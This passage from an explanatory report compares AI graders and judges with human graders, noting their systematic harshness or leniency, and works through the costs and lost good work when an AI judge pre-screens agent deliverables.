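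Automatic graders can also be consistently too harsh or too lenient. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared seven AI graders with teaching assistants on up to 56 student projects, marked out of 100. All seven gave lower marks on average, by 6 to 48 points. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 41 points lower, but its marks had the highest correlation with the assistants' (0.74). A team could correct much of a steady bias by having people grade a sample. The AI graders used a slightly different rubric and had no report of what happened when the code ran, which may explain some of the gap.

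On business cases, by contrast, the judge in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) was 6.4 percentage points more lenient than human graders. A correction that works for one judge and one kind of work may therefore make another judge's scores less accurate.

It would cost less to have an AI judge screen the work first and people review only what it accepts. On AgentHorizon's harder items, which Lù and colleagues selected because three other models often misjudged them, GPT-5.5 accepted 71.8% of the valid recordings and rejected 90.0% of the invalid ones. If it did equally well on the 100 episodes above, and 25 of the deliverables were good, it would accept 18 of the good ones and 7 or 8 of the bad ones. Reviewing only those at a 27% ratio would cost about $5,500 instead of $21,600, plus the price of the judge.

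The company would lose 7 good deliverables, which would cost $5,600 to replace by hand, but it would still save money overall. Someone measuring the agent's success rate would report 18% instead of 25%, even if the human reviewers made no mistakes. A more lenient judge would lose less good work but save less money. Qwen 3.6 27B, given the recordings directly, accepted 93.8% of the valid ones but rejected only 61.5% of the invalid ones. At those rates it would pass 23 of the 25 good deliverables, and people would have to review about 52 deliverables in total, at a cost of $11,300.
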